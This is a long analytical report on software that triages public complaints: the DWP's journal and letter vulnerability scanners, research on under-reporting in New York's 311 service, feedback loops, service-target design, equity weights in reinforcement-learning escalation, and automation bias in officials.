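Misspellings can also cause the model to miss a message. When DWP prepared the data, it removed very rare words, which include most misspellings. In the invented example above, typing "evictd" lowers the message's score by 2.5 points. The probability falls from 38 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the message is no longer flagged, though a person would understand it. DWP could add common misspellings to the search patterns when it retrains the model, but it has not said whether it does.

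DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk, but says it is partly mitigated because the tool only prioritises messages and staff reply to all of them. A person who spells badly should therefore get an answer, but it may come too late. Those affected are likely to include people with dyslexia, people writing in a second language and people typing on a phone in distress. One claimant told Amnesty International that she was "quite illiterate" and could not open the letters DWP sent to her phone. Welsh speakers may have a similar problem, because Welsh words would be rare in a collection of mostly English messages. DWP completed an equality impact assessment, but its public record contains no results by group.

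Removing common words could matter too. Lists of "stop words", the common words that software discards, often include "not", "be", "here" and "more". A typical list would reduce "I don't want to be here any more" to "want". DWP removed stop words but has not published its list, so it may have kept the words that matter.

Some people will not write the message at all. When a couple claims together, both partners can read everything in the journal, and DWP tells staff not to mention support for domestic abuse there. A claimant whose partner is violent has every reason to be just as careful. Whatever its threshold, the scanner cannot flag a message she was too afraid to send, and the count of missed messages doesn't include it. A letter would be safer, if she can post one and nobody else opens the reply.

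### Sorting letters without examples

DWP calls letters that are not on one of its own forms "whitemail". According to *DWP AI* (Dent, 2025), the name comes from the white envelopes individuals tend to use, and DWP introduced its whitemail scanner in 2023. DWP (2024) told members of the House of Lords that it received about 22,000 of these letters a day and could now identify vulnerable people among them within a day rather than weeks. The number of letters has since risen to about 25,000 a day.

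According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, software converts scanned letters, including handwriting, into text and removes personal data. A model checks the text for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability. If it finds any, the letter's reference number and the relevant theme go on a daily list, which an analytics team reviews before alerting the office that pays the benefit or a specialist team. Letters without such signs go to a second tool, which assigns one of nine subjects, such as a change of address or bank account.

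The model had no past letters with staff flags to learn from. DWP used BART, a language model that Facebook's researchers published in 2019, in a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zero-shot classification uses these judgments to sort text. The software treats the letter as the first sentence and adds a second, such as "This is about domestic abuse." If the model judges that the second follows from the first, the letter gets that label.

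Suppose a woman writes that her husband keeps her bank card and checks her phone. A keyword rule would probably miss the letter because it contains neither "abuse" nor "violence". BART might give "follows" a score of 2 and "contradicts" a score of −0.5. The usual calculation converts these to a probability of e^2/(e^2 + e^(−0.5)), or about 92 per cent, and the scanner flags the letter if that is above the threshold. A different second sentence, such as "This is about domestic violence", could score much lower because she has not described any violence.

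The designers' choice of themes therefore affects who gets help, and they adjusted the synonyms and thresholds during testing. DWP names only five of the eight vulnerability themes: suicide and self-harm, domestic violence and abuse, drug and alcohol misuse, mental health, and financial hardship. Outsiders can't tell whether the other three would cover a man who writes that he is sleeping in his car.

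DWP uses a different list, of eight categories, for the support needs that staff record on Universal Credit claims. Neil Couling, a director general, described it to MPs in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding Vulnerable Claimants* (2025). The list includes care leavers, former offenders, homelessness and difficulties with English, and has an "other" box where staff can record mental health. Of the five themes that DWP has named for letters, only drug and alcohol misuse has its own category on this list. The lists serve different purposes, but comparing them shows how much the idea of a vulnerable person can vary within one department.

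DWP developed the scanner through The Garage, its partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Most of the developers, and their leader, came from Accenture and worked under DWP project managers. When Dent asked about the model in 2024, DWP said only that it was "pre-trained", and she wondered by whom and on what data. DWP named both the contractor and the model in its record, published in November 2025.

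### Fifteen invented letters for each theme

DWP tested the letter scanner on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. Advanced Customer Support, the team that leads on vulnerable claimants, supplied the dummy letters used to test the vulnerability themes. DWP says the model had no failures on the test set.

Fifteen documents are too few to establish much. A model that missed one letter in ten would still get all 15 right about a fifth of the time (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). The developers also used the test material to adjust the synonyms and thresholds, so some of the success comes from fitting the scanner to those documents. Invented letters about financial hardship also tend to make it the main subject, while a real letter may mention an empty fridge in the fourth paragraph of a complaint about a missing form.

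Real letters can also be too long for BART, which can take in about 1,024 tokens at once, or roughly 750 English words. DWP does not explain how the scanner handles longer letters. If it cuts them off at that point, it would miss a threat on the last page. Splitting them into parts would avoid this.

It is also unclear how much of each letter remains after DWP removes personal data. The department says it removes protected characteristics, which in British law include disability and pregnancy, before the model processes a letter. Applied strictly, this would delete "I am seven months pregnant" from a letter about having no money for food. It would also make the mental health theme hard to apply, because a long-term mental illness can count as a disability. In practice the software probably removes names, addresses and numbers and leaves most of the rest.

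After the launch, staff reviewed the scanner's output every day and the developers adjusted the thresholds further. DWP reports that precision improved but gives no figures for precision or recall. If staff reviewed mainly the letters on the daily list, they would have seen the false alarms but not the letters the scanner missed. If the developers raised the thresholds, precision may have improved while the scanner missed more letters from people who need help.

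In February 2025, an MP asked how effective the letter scanner was. The minister, Western (2025), in *Department for Work and Pensions*, gave no figures but replied that staff had widely adopted it because of its "positive impact on customer experience". DWP's *Pensioner poverty and digital exclusion* also mentions a Civil Service award for it. Neither the reply nor the award shows how many vulnerable people the scanner found whom staff would otherwise have reached too late. The best evidence of a benefit is the claim that it cut the wait from weeks to a day. That is plausible, because software can read 25,000 letters overnight and DWP's staff could not, but it applies only to the people on the daily list.

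### Whose judgement each scanner carries

| | Journal scanner | Letter scanner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads | About 2 million Universal Credit messages a month | About 25,000 letters a day |
| Built by | DWP | Mostly Accenture developers, under DWP managers |
| Method | Logistic regression over words and phrases | Zero-shot classification with BART |
| What counts as urgent | What specialist staff flagged in the past | Whatever fits the theme names the designers chose |
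| Published results | Precision 15.3%, recall 79.7% | None |
| First person to see a flag | The claimant's case manager | An analytics team |
| Earlier arrangement | Replaced flagging by hand | Added to ordinary casework |

Past officials have more influence on the journal scanner, which applies a pattern learned from tens of thousands of their judgements, including any blind spots. Current case managers can change that pattern over time by adding and removing flags. This gives frontline officials some say in the design, but only one message at a time, and DWP's data scientists decide when to retrain the scanner. The designers also made choices, such as where to set the threshold and which rare words to drop.

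The letter scanner's designers defined vulnerability as a set of named themes. They can change a theme in an afternoon without collecting new letters, and the change applies to all 25,000 letters the next day. This makes it quick both to fix mistakes and to introduce them. Frontline judgement entered the design through the dummy letters and feedback from specialist teams. Reviewers on the analytics team can remove a name from the list, but they can add someone the scanner did not flag only if they also look at the unflagged letters.

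The last row of the table may matter most to claimants. If the letter scanner misses a vulnerable person, they wait as long as everyone did before 2023, so in principle the scanner leaves nobody much worse off. But the journal scanner replaced specialist staff who were already flagging messages. If DWP measured recall against their flags, about one in five of the messages they would have flagged no longer gets an automatic flag, while the other four get one sooner. This is probably an improvement overall if a day's delay is dangerous, but some claimants are worse off, and the overall figures do not identify them.

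DWP also checks phone calls. Elizabeth Fairburn, its customer experience director, told the committee in February 2025 that a "word screen" covered 40 per cent of calls and let staff step in if a caller seemed distressed. When the minister Stephen Timms asked whether this was AI, she said it was "just a call listening service". The journal scanner, which DWP has publicly recorded as an algorithm, also starts with a word search.

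### What claimants knew

In January 2025 the press reported that DWP did not tell benefit claimants that software was reading their letters. *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks* (Toth, 2025) reports that an internal data protection assessment had concluded that claimants "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called the processing of medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent "deeply troubling".

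Consent is the weaker half of that complaint, because DWP generally relies on its legal functions rather than on consent to process personal data, and a person who needs a benefit is hardly free to refuse. Not telling people is harder to justify. If claimants knew about the scanners, some might learn which words get a quick response, as some callers to Beijing's hotline have, but few would want to lie to get a call from somebody trained to ask about suicide or abuse. Some might also write less openly, which would be a loss, but that would be their choice.

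The department's main reply was that people remain in charge. Couling told the committee that the letters "do all get looked at" and that the AI highlights the vulnerable cases. PublicTechnology reports that case managers also read every journal message, flagged or not. This addresses the fear that software might discard a letter, but not the concern about delay, since Couling also said it takes time to get to all the letters. Reading a message doesn't guarantee a useful response either. In October 2025 the MP Anna Dixon described a deaf constituent whom DWP kept asking, through the journal, to phone about a claim, even though the constituent kept replying that this was impossible.

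Another reply was that DWP does inform people. Asked in July 2025 whether claimants learn that algorithms have assessed their claims, Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*, pointed to the department's privacy policy, the *Personal information charter*. The charter mentions AI that helps deliver "efficient and effective services" and profiling that helps offer people extra support. It does not name either scanner or say that software checks journal messages for signs of danger.

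Speaking of the department in general, Timms had told MPs in February that things DWP ought to have published "have been hidden", and that this had damaged trust in it. On 29 October 2025 its digital chief, Helen Wylie, told MPs that DWP had a responsibility to introduce AI in a way that was "transparent and open to all", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP follow-up Autumn 2025* (2025). DWP published its record of the journal scanner the next day and that of the letter scanner four weeks later, about two years after it had begun scanning letters. The records are far more detailed than the privacy policy, and most of what outsiders can say about the scanners' weaknesses comes from them. But they are written for specialists, and the journal need not direct claimants to them.

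### "N/A"

In the appeals and review section of both records, DWP answered "N/A" (not applicable). It gave no reason for the journal scanner, but for the letter scanner it explained that the output does not affect whether a benefit is awarded or the amount.

That explanation is true of the scanner's direct effect, and as with most triage there is no formal decision to challenge. But it leaves out what happens when staff learn that somebody is vulnerable. A sanction cuts a Universal Credit payment because the claimant has not met a condition. Couling told the committee that before DWP imposes one, the official is meant to consider the person's vulnerabilities. The bar for a sanction is higher for people with mental health difficulties.

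Suppose a man writes in his journal that he has stopped leaving the house, and misses an appointment the following week. If the scanner flags his message, his case manager may phone him and record his difficulties before anyone considers a sanction. Otherwise, the official considering a sanction may see only the missed appointment. If the man is sanctioned, he can challenge the decision, and should have a good case if he finds his message and cites it. A flag might have prevented the sanction, but he can't ask anyone to review the scanner's failure to flag his message, and nothing would tell him that it had failed.

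DWP had promised more in an earlier parliamentary answer, where it said that review or appeal options were built into all of its benefit processes, even where data protection law did not require them. DWP could reconcile this with "N/A" by arguing that sorting messages is not a benefit process. The promise would then not cover triage, however long a message had to wait.

A false flag can affect people too. Someone who writes that the jobcentre's letters are "killing me" may get a worried phone call, or a home visit if nobody answers. Most people would forgive that, but someone who distrusts the authorities might stop writing frankly. Case managers can remove the flag. Claimants have the right to see the data DWP holds about them and, in some circumstances, to object to its use, but they would first need to know about the scanner.

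DWP (2024) told a member of the House of Lords that it did not train staff to assess AI decisions because AI did not replace human judgement. Staff who read the journal do get training in responding to urgent messages, and guidance when a new feature arrives. For the letter scanner, DWP entered "N/A" under training. Yet DWP's case for having no appeal depends on the staff who review the software's output noticing when it is wrong.

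## New York's 311 service

Britain's message scanners can only rank people who have already written. Researchers in New York have used records from 311, the city's non-emergency line, to try to estimate what goes unreported or is reported late.

New York City's 311 service received 11 million contacts from July to October 2025, the first four months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the city's *Preliminary Mayor's Management Report*. NYC311 accepts more than 500 types of service request. It handles intake and triage, and other agencies respond.

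The category list is partly political. In 2024 council members considered bills to create new request types, including one for siren noise. Joe Morrisroe, the deputy commissioner for 311, invited them to tell his office about gaps in the list, because a responding agency can agree to a new type without a law, according to citymeetings.nyc (2024).

### Need and willingness to complain

The number of 311 complaints from a district depends on how readily residents report problems as well as on how many problems there are. Ten reports of fallen branches may come from a district with ten fallen branches and attentive residents, or from one with thirty where few people call. An agency that assigns crews by the number of complaints will treat the two districts alike.

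In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) tried to measure need separately from complaints. They trained a model on heat and hot-water violations from 2013 to 2016 to predict which of about 140,000 New York residential buildings whose owners live elsewhere would receive one. The model used features such as a building's age, value, ownership and boiler. The researchers then compared its predictions for the winter of 2016–17 with tenants' complaints.

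| | No violation predicted | Violation predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No complaint | 98,526 buildings | 19,317 buildings ("under-reporting") |
| At least one complaint | 7,498 buildings ("over-reporting") | 14,652 buildings |

The under-reporting buildings clustered in upper Manhattan, the Lower East Side and Bushwick in Brooklyn. Their neighbourhoods had higher unemployment, more residents with limited English and more ethnic-minority residents than the neighbourhoods of over-reporting buildings. Over-reporting was most common on the Upper East and Upper West Sides and in Midtown, where rents are high.

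The number of silent buildings is much less certain than the pattern. The model predicted violations in 24 per cent of buildings, but the city had issued them in only about 5 per cent during the years covered by the training data, so many of the 19,317 buildings may have had working boilers. However, the 5 per cent may be too low, because an inspector normally comes only after a complaint, and a cold building where nobody calls is recorded as having no violation. Kontokosta and colleagues wanted a measure of need that did not depend on complaints, but violations are only partly independent of them.

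### What duplicate reports reveal

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to measure reporting speed without outside data. The city's parks department, where Bhandaram worked, looks after street trees and links reports of the same incident. When a branch hangs over a pavement, for example, several passers-by may report it. The first report shows that the branch is there, and the rate of later reports indicates how quickly people in that place report such problems.

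The method assumes that reports about an incident follow a Poisson process, arriving independently at a constant average rate of λ a day. The average wait from the incident to the first report and the average wait from the first report to the second are then both 1/λ days. The city can't observe the first wait, because nobody records when the branch cracked, but it has the dates of both reports.

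For each incident, the researchers start a clock at the first report. They stop it when the city inspects or does the work, or after 100 days at the latest. If the clock runs for *d* days and *M* duplicates arrive in that time, the probability of that count is (λd)^M · e^(−λd) / M!. Multiplying these probabilities over all incidents and taking the logarithm gives (total duplicates) × ln λ − λ × (total days), plus terms that do not contain λ. This expression is largest when

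λ = total duplicates / total incident-days.

In a hypothetical example, a busy district has 200 duplicate reports over 1,000 incident-days. That is 0.2 reports a day, so a new problem waits 5 days on average for its first report. A quiet district with 60 duplicates over 1,000 incident-days has a rate of 0.06 a day and an average wait of about 17 days. Because 60 is not a large count, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 13 to 22 days for the quiet district's average.

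Complaint totals could hide this difference completely. If every hazard disappeared by itself after ten days, people would report 86 per cent of them in the busy district and 45 per cent in the quiet one (1 − e^(−10λ)). The city would then record about 45 hazards in each district even if the busy one had 52 and the quiet one 100. Liu and colleagues prove that without the duplicates, nobody could tell from the reports whether a district had few hazards and reported them quickly or had many and reported them slowly.

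The observation period has to start after the first report. Every incident in the records has at least one report, so counting that first one would make reporting look prompt in every district. The department may inspect sooner when more people report, which ends the period earlier. The researchers prove that this causes no bias as long as the end time depends on the reporting rate λ only through reports that have already arrived. Always ending the period just before the second report would break this condition and leave no duplicates to count.

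### Where the method can fail

Liu and colleagues' method assumes that people report independently of each other. This is reasonable for a tree on a public street but not for a cold building, where tenants talk to each other and may organise their calls. Liu and colleagues say that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. New York therefore can't use it to estimate how many tenants in cold buildings don't complain, even though the housing department also groups duplicate complaints.

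Five calls from one person would also look like reports from five people. The parks department gave the researchers anonymised caller details so they could remove such repeats where callers had identified themselves. Duplicate reports were available only for incidents the department had inspected, which accounted for 63 per cent of requests.

The reporting rate must also stay the same after the first report. It would fall if officials marked the tree as reported, or if people assumed that somebody else had already called. To allow for this, the researchers' main model assumes that some incidents can never attract a second report, and it puts their share at 66 per cent. If two thirds of the 1,000 incident-days in the busy district came from such incidents, its 200 duplicates would belong to the other 340 days or so, and the average wait would be under 2 days instead of 5. The ratio between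 the two districts' waits would not change if the share was the same in both, so the comparisons between places are more reliable than the waits themselves.

### New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues started with 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020, which yielded 81,638 usable incidents. They let the reporting rate vary with the type of problem, the inspector's risk score, the condition of the tree and the location, so that they could compare similar problems in different places. The table gives their estimated average wait before anyone reports a problem with an average-sized tree.

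| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The gap is wider between smaller areas. People in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems at about three times the rate of people in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with more white residents, more residents with degrees or higher incomes, but each association is small. An area one standard deviation above average in its share of white residents had a reporting rate about 6 per cent higher. Population density had one of the strongest associations, probably because more people walk past each tree in dense areas.

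So a low reporting rate does not always mean that residents are unwilling to complain. On a quiet street, it may take days for anybody to see the branch. A scheduled inspection would help with that, but a publicity campaign would do little. Arguably, a branch over an empty pavement can wait longer because it endangers fewer people, though it is still a danger to anyone who walks under it.

The researchers tested their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which damaged trees on a known afternoon in August 2020. The department received 15,266 requests that day, compared with the usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average delays correlated strongly with the predictions (0.88). For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. A manager can therefore use the estimates to identify areas that report late, but not to judge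 reliably how long a particular branch has been hanging.

Liu and colleagues analysed more than 900,000 Chicago requests about streets and water. People reported open fire hydrants fastest, and reporting rates again varied a lot between neighbourhoods. Density and the share of Black residents had the same associations with reporting rates as in New York, but some other characteristics did not, so other cities can't simply apply New York's corrections.

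Late reporting is only part of the delay. For the most dangerous tree problems, the median time from occurrence to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. In the Bronx, people reported quickly, but the department took a long time to finish the work. The researchers suggest ranking requests by when the problem probably began instead of when the report arrived. If reports of hazardous trees in Manhattan and Queens arrived on the same morning, the Queens tree would go first because it had probably been dangerous for two days longer. The department was considering this and other changes when the researchers wrote.

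### Floods that nobody reported

Another way to detect under-reporting is to compare neighbouring areas. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) does this for street flooding after Hurricane Ida in September 2021. If residents of one area report no flood but residents of every area around it do, that area probably flooded too.

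Their model gives each of 2,221 census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, a hidden state of +1 for flooded or −1 for dry. The probability that a tract flooded is 1/(1 + e^(−2(a + bS))), where S is the sum of its neighbours' states, *a* reflects how common floods are and *b* reflects how strongly neighbours resemble each other. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.15 for Ida. For a tract with six neighbours, the odds of a flood are about 37 times as high if all six flooded as if all six stayed dry.

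A flooded tract then produces a report with some probability, and a dry one never does. The lower that probability, the less silence reduces the chance that the tract is flooded. Suppose that chance, judging by neighbouring tracts, is 50 per cent. Silence lowers it to about 17 per cent (0.1/0.6) if residents would report a flood 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 44 per cent (0.4/0.9) if they would report it 20 per cent of the time.

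Agostini and colleagues fitted two versions of their model. One gave every tract the same probability of reporting, and the other let it depend on population, income, education, race, age and home ownership. They gave both versions the reports from roughly the first four hours and tested how well each predicted which tracts would report in the following days. The two did about equally well. Given a tract that later reported and one that did not, they ranked the one that reported higher 68 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a count of neighbouring tracts that had reported.

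But the two versions would have sent help to different people. The researchers had each version choose the 100 tracts most likely to have flooded among those with no reports. The version with a single reporting probability chose tracts with fewer non-white residents and fewer people without a high school diploma. The other chose a set closer in make-up to all the tracts without reports. Over three storms, it estimated that white residents' reporting rate was 24 per cent higher than Black residents' and 18 per cent higher than Hispanic residents'.

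Nobody knows where the unreported floods were, so a choice that matches the population is not necessarily right. Flooding depends on drains and slopes, which the model does not include. Still, a city that tested the two versions only on reports would have found no reason to prefer either, and would have chosen whom to help without realizing it.

### How the records confirm the model

A model that learns where problems are from complaint volume can lead to new data that seems to confirm its predictions. Suppose a busy district and a quiet one each have 100 broken branches a month, and people report 80 in the busy district and 40 in the quiet one. The model predicts twice as much damage in the busy district, and the city uses the prediction to place 15 extra inspections.

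If the city divides them in proportion, 10 go to the busy district and 5 to the quiet one. Each finds another branch, so the records now show 90 and 45, and the prediction of two to one appears exactly right. If the city instead sends all 15 to the top-ranked district, the records show 95 and 40, and the next model will predict a wider gap. The gap would grow further if residents of the quiet district decided that reporting was pointless.

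Checking the model against new complaints would not reveal the problem. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million ratings from inspections that no complaint had prompted. The inspections covered streets, parks, rats, food businesses and consumer protection. The table shows how each model's predictions correlate with the real complaints and with the real ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

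| Model trained on | Predicting complaints | Predicting inspection ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints only | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Complaints and inspections | 0.24 | 0.53 |

A manager who judged the models by how well they forecast complaints would choose the first model, which provides almost no information about street conditions. Complaints were a useful guide to rat problems but added little for the other four subjects.

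In *A Cautionary Tail*, Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), three Washington, D.C., city employees, sent out inspectors to test a model for finding rats that nobody had reported. Because they knew reporting was uneven, they left complaint history out of the model's inputs and used features such as restaurants, alleys and old buildings instead. But the model could learn only from blocks where somebody had complained and an inspector had then looked for burrows.

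The model did well on new complaints. Inspectors found burrows at 56 per cent of the places it had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and at 74 per cent of those between 0.8 and 0.9. The city then inspected 100 places that the model had picked, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Inspectors found burrows at 48 per cent of the places in the lowest probability band and 46 per cent of those in the highest, so the model's ranking of these places was not useful.

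These figures are rough, because each band had only about 25 inspections and the two teams disagreed about 8 of the 25 places both visited. But they are far too low for a model that had predicted more than 80 per cent in the top band. A phone call about rats seems to provide information that the presence of restaurants and alleys does not. A lack of complaints is therefore sometimes good evidence that a place has no rats, and a correction for under-reporting can go too far. These inspections also found burrows about as often as the city's ordinary responses to complaints, which did so 46 per cent of the time.

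The two studies support different parts of the loop. One gives evidence that complaints misrepresent conditions, and the other that tests on complaint data miss this. Neither study examined a system that a city had deployed and retrained for years, so how fast the gap grows in practice is unknown.

### Designing service targets

A city that wants to correct for any of this has to decide openly who should wait. One way New York can do this is through the service targets it has required agencies to set for 311 requests since 2008. The parks department, for instance, promises to respond to a report of illegal tree damage within 8 days.

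The targets have little bearing on how quickly inspectors respond. Hazardous trees have a looser target, 14 days, yet inspectors generally reach them sooner than cases of illegal damage. Liu and Garg (2024), in *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, report that the department finds its own targets too inaccurate to meet or to guide its work. Houston avoids this by setting targets that its departments have met 90 per cent of the time in the past. Such targets are realistic, but if a neighbourhood has been neglected, they make the same poor service its future standard.

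Liu and Garg treat the target as something to design, given a limited number of inspectors. The city decides how many inspections each borough gets, and how each borough divides them between types of request. In their basic model, the city can meet a target of *z* days for at least 90 per cent of the requests that inspectors handle if (c − s) × z is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Here *c* is the number of inspections a day reserved for that type and *s* is the number of requests a day. With 10 inspections for 8 requests, the city can promise 1.2 days. With 10 for 9.5, it can promise only 4.6, and with 10 for 10 it can't promise anything. Shortening the target in one place therefore means taking spare capacity from somewhere else.

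Plans are compared on two losses. The efficiency loss adds up delays across the city, weighted by how serious each type of request is, and counts a request that nobody inspects as a delay of 100 days. The equity loss is the gap between the best-served and worst-served boroughs for the same type of request. The city then tries to minimize γ × efficiency loss + (1 − γ) × equity loss, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

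Liu and Garg replayed the 75,076 tree requests of 2019, using the number of inspections the department carried out each day, and searched thousands of plans. Losses in the table are scaled so that the department's actual losses equal 100.

| Plan | Efficiency loss | Equity loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the department did | 100 | 100 |
| Most efficient | 80 | 83 |
| Balanced | 81 | 45 |
| Most equitable | 90 | 43 |

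The most equitable plan is 12.8 per cent less efficient than the most efficient one and has a 48.3 per cent smaller gap between boroughs. The balanced plan achieves nearly all of that reduction and is only about 1 per cent less efficient than the most efficient plan. This is possible partly because a long delay in one borough increases both the city's total delay and the gap. All three plans also did better than the department's real decisions when the researchers replayed 2021 and 2022. In 2021 the most equitable plan was also the most efficient, so the efficiency lost to equity is small enough to be hidden by differences between years.

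The comparison with the department is less impressive than it looks, because the software was designed to minimise these two losses and the department was not trying to. Under the software's plans, the department would inspect almost 90 per cent of hazards, up from about 80, but in many boroughs it would drop 80 to 90 per cent of some minor requests, such as those for pruning. When Liu and Garg raised the penalty for ignoring a request, the plans neglected minor requests even more. The department told them that it deals with such backlogs in special periods with extra staff, which the model leaves out.

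How equitable a plan appears also depends on when the delay is counted from. Liu and Garg count it from the report, which leaves out the extra two days that a hazard in Queens waits before anyone reports it. Their most equitable plan cuts Queens's share of inspections from 39.6 to 35.4 per cent and raises Manhattan's from 7.2 to 8.2. They note that a city could add the duplicate method's estimates of that wait. The equity loss compares whole boroughs, so it would not capture a gap between Harlem and the Upper East Side.

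The parks department had not finished redesigning its targets when Liu and Garg last revised their paper, and had not used their results.

### Software that learns what to escalate

Service targets apply to types of request, but Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, studied decisions about individual complaints. They covered several kinds of complaint to New York's buildings department, including those about boilers, cranes, heating, scaffolds and lifts. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and gradually learns which earn the highest reward. The actions vary by subject, but typically include inspecting now, escalating a complaint, grouping it with similar ones and deferring it.

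The reward for each step is

r = α₁ × speed − α₂ × cost + α₃ × equity + α₄ × retention,

where the four weights add up to 1 and "retention" stands for keeping homes habitable and tenants in them. The equity term is the difference between richer and poorer areas in the share of problems that the software correctly escalates, with a minus sign in front. If it escalates 120 of 1,000 problems in richer areas and 80 of 1,000 in poorer ones, the term is −0.04.

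A small change in α₃ can change which area gets the last inspector of the day. In an invented example, sending the inspector to a richer area scores 1.0 for speed and −0.5 for equity, while sending the inspector to a poorer area scores 0.9 and −0.2. With weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for equity, the richer area wins, 0.70 to 0.68. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the poorer area wins, 0.57 to 0.55.

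Aldridge and colleagues found that the department's current method correctly escalated fewer complaints in poorer areas, even among complaints of similar severity. Software trained without the equity term narrowed this gap but did not close it. Software trained with the term came close to equal treatment and handled 4 to 7 per cent fewer complaints.

These results come from simulations on past data, which record only what happened after the action the department took. If the department deferred a complaint and never visited, nobody knows whether an inspector would have found a defect. The simulation fills that gap with averages from other cases, which are scarcest in the areas the department neglected. The researchers report that their software's advantage holds up better under moderate distortion of this kind than the gains in equity do.

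Some of the simulations are also far from the real workload. The simulated heating agency handles at most four complaints a day, a tiny fraction of what the city receives in cold weather. The software closed about 101 violations in a simulated year, while choosing at random closed 80. For lifts, the department's existing rule of thumb scored better than the learned policies. In a test on general complaint triage, the software failed on a year of data it had not seen. The researchers advise against deploying it without a trial in real operation.

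To correct for under-reporting, Aldridge and colleagues want to divide escalations by the estimated number of problems instead of the number of complaints. They say they follow the duplicate method, but their formula sets the probability of reporting at 1 minus the share of complaints that are duplicates. A district with 100 complaints, 60 of them duplicates, would have a reporting probability of 0.4 and an estimated 250 problems, while another with 100 complaints, 10 of them duplicates, would have a probability of 0.9 and about 111 problems. In Liu and colleagues' method many duplicates indicate fast reporting, so this correction is backwards and would direct extra help to districts that already complain readily. Aldridge and colleagues describe the correction as part of the reward in one place and as future work in another, so it is unclear whether it affected the 4 to 7 per cent.

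Aldridge and colleagues' proposals for breaking the feedback loop are more useful. They suggest sending inspectors to a random sample of low-priority complaints, which would show what the ranking misses. They also propose regularly checking outcomes by income and race, and giving the software a bonus for escalating complaints from areas where it has little recent data. Each proposal would take some inspections away from the complaints that look most urgent.

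### Who chooses the weight

Whoever sets α₃ or γ decides whose problem waits, even by leaving the equity weight at zero. Liu and Garg say this choice belongs to policymakers, while Aldridge and colleagues say it belongs to the agency and the communities it serves.

In practice, much of the choosing happens earlier and less visibly, in setting the numbers a model uses. Liu and Garg needed a weight for the seriousness of each type of request. The risk scores that inspectors had recorded hardly differed between types, so the researchers assigned weights in consultation with parks staff: 10 for a hazard, 8 for illegal damage and 4 for pruning or roots under a pavement. The staff know trees, and the plans still beat the department's record under most other weights. But no elected official chose these weights, and they are part of the reason most pruning requests get no visit. Similarly, the boiler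 simulation treated a missed defect as 26 times as bad as a needless visit, so one version of the software sent inspectors to more than a third of the boilers.

The agency's managers have the most obvious authority over an equity weight, since they already allocate its inspectors. That authority probably covers reordering a day's visits. But moving four per cent of the city's tree inspections, about 2,000 a year, out of Queens looks more like a budget decision, and council members from Queens would expect to debate it. In Beijing, the municipal government sets such weights itself and changes them when its priorities change, so it is at least clear who is responsible.

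New York's council has concentrated on other parts of the process. Besides the bills on categories, a March 2026 proposal would make 311 reopen a request sent to the wrong agency, forward it and tell the resident, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 800* (2026). intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 852* (2026) summarises another bill, which would make 311 say when an agency cannot resolve a request. intro.nyc lists both as in committee. They would help residents whose complaints went astray, but neither concerns the order in which an agency takes up the complaints it accepts.

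The city also has to publish a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, with brief descriptions (City & State, *How NYC government is using AI*, 2026). The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026) compiles the list, which includes tools that help make decisions as well as those that make them. The office says a record number of agencies reported a record number of tools in the latest edition. Residents can learn from a brief description that software ranks their complaints without learning how much weight it gives to speed over equal treatment. Aldridge and colleagues want agencies to publish these weights as policy statements open to democratic review.

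Publishing weights would help researchers and council staff, but few residents could tell what an α₃ of 0.3 meant for their street. A service target is easier to use. If the parks department promised to inspect tree hazards within 3 days in every borough, a Queens resident could count the days herself and ask her council member why the target was 3 days and not 2. The count would begin only when somebody reported the tree.

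## Experiments that vary the reviewer or the message

When critics object to software ranking people's complaints, agencies usually answer that a person still decides. At DWP, for example, case managers can remove a flag. How convincing that answer is depends on what officials do with the rankings. A separate worry is that the same problem might have ranked differently if somebody else had described it, which a reviewer can't tell from a single message.

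Records from working systems seldom show whether the software changed an official's decision or whether the sender's name changed a message's score, because they don't include the same case handled without the software or the same message scored under another name. Experiments can provide both comparisons.

### Advice that officials ought to doubt

Automation bias means following a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion means rejecting the advice even when the computer is the better judge. According to earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure may increase automation bias, and having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. That evidence suggests a complaints office is prone to automation bias, because its staff are short of time and hardly anyone outside will notice that they left a complaint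 at the bottom of the list.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that human experts had. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the experts', and a second experiment with 904 people gave the same result. Participants may still have deferred too much to both.

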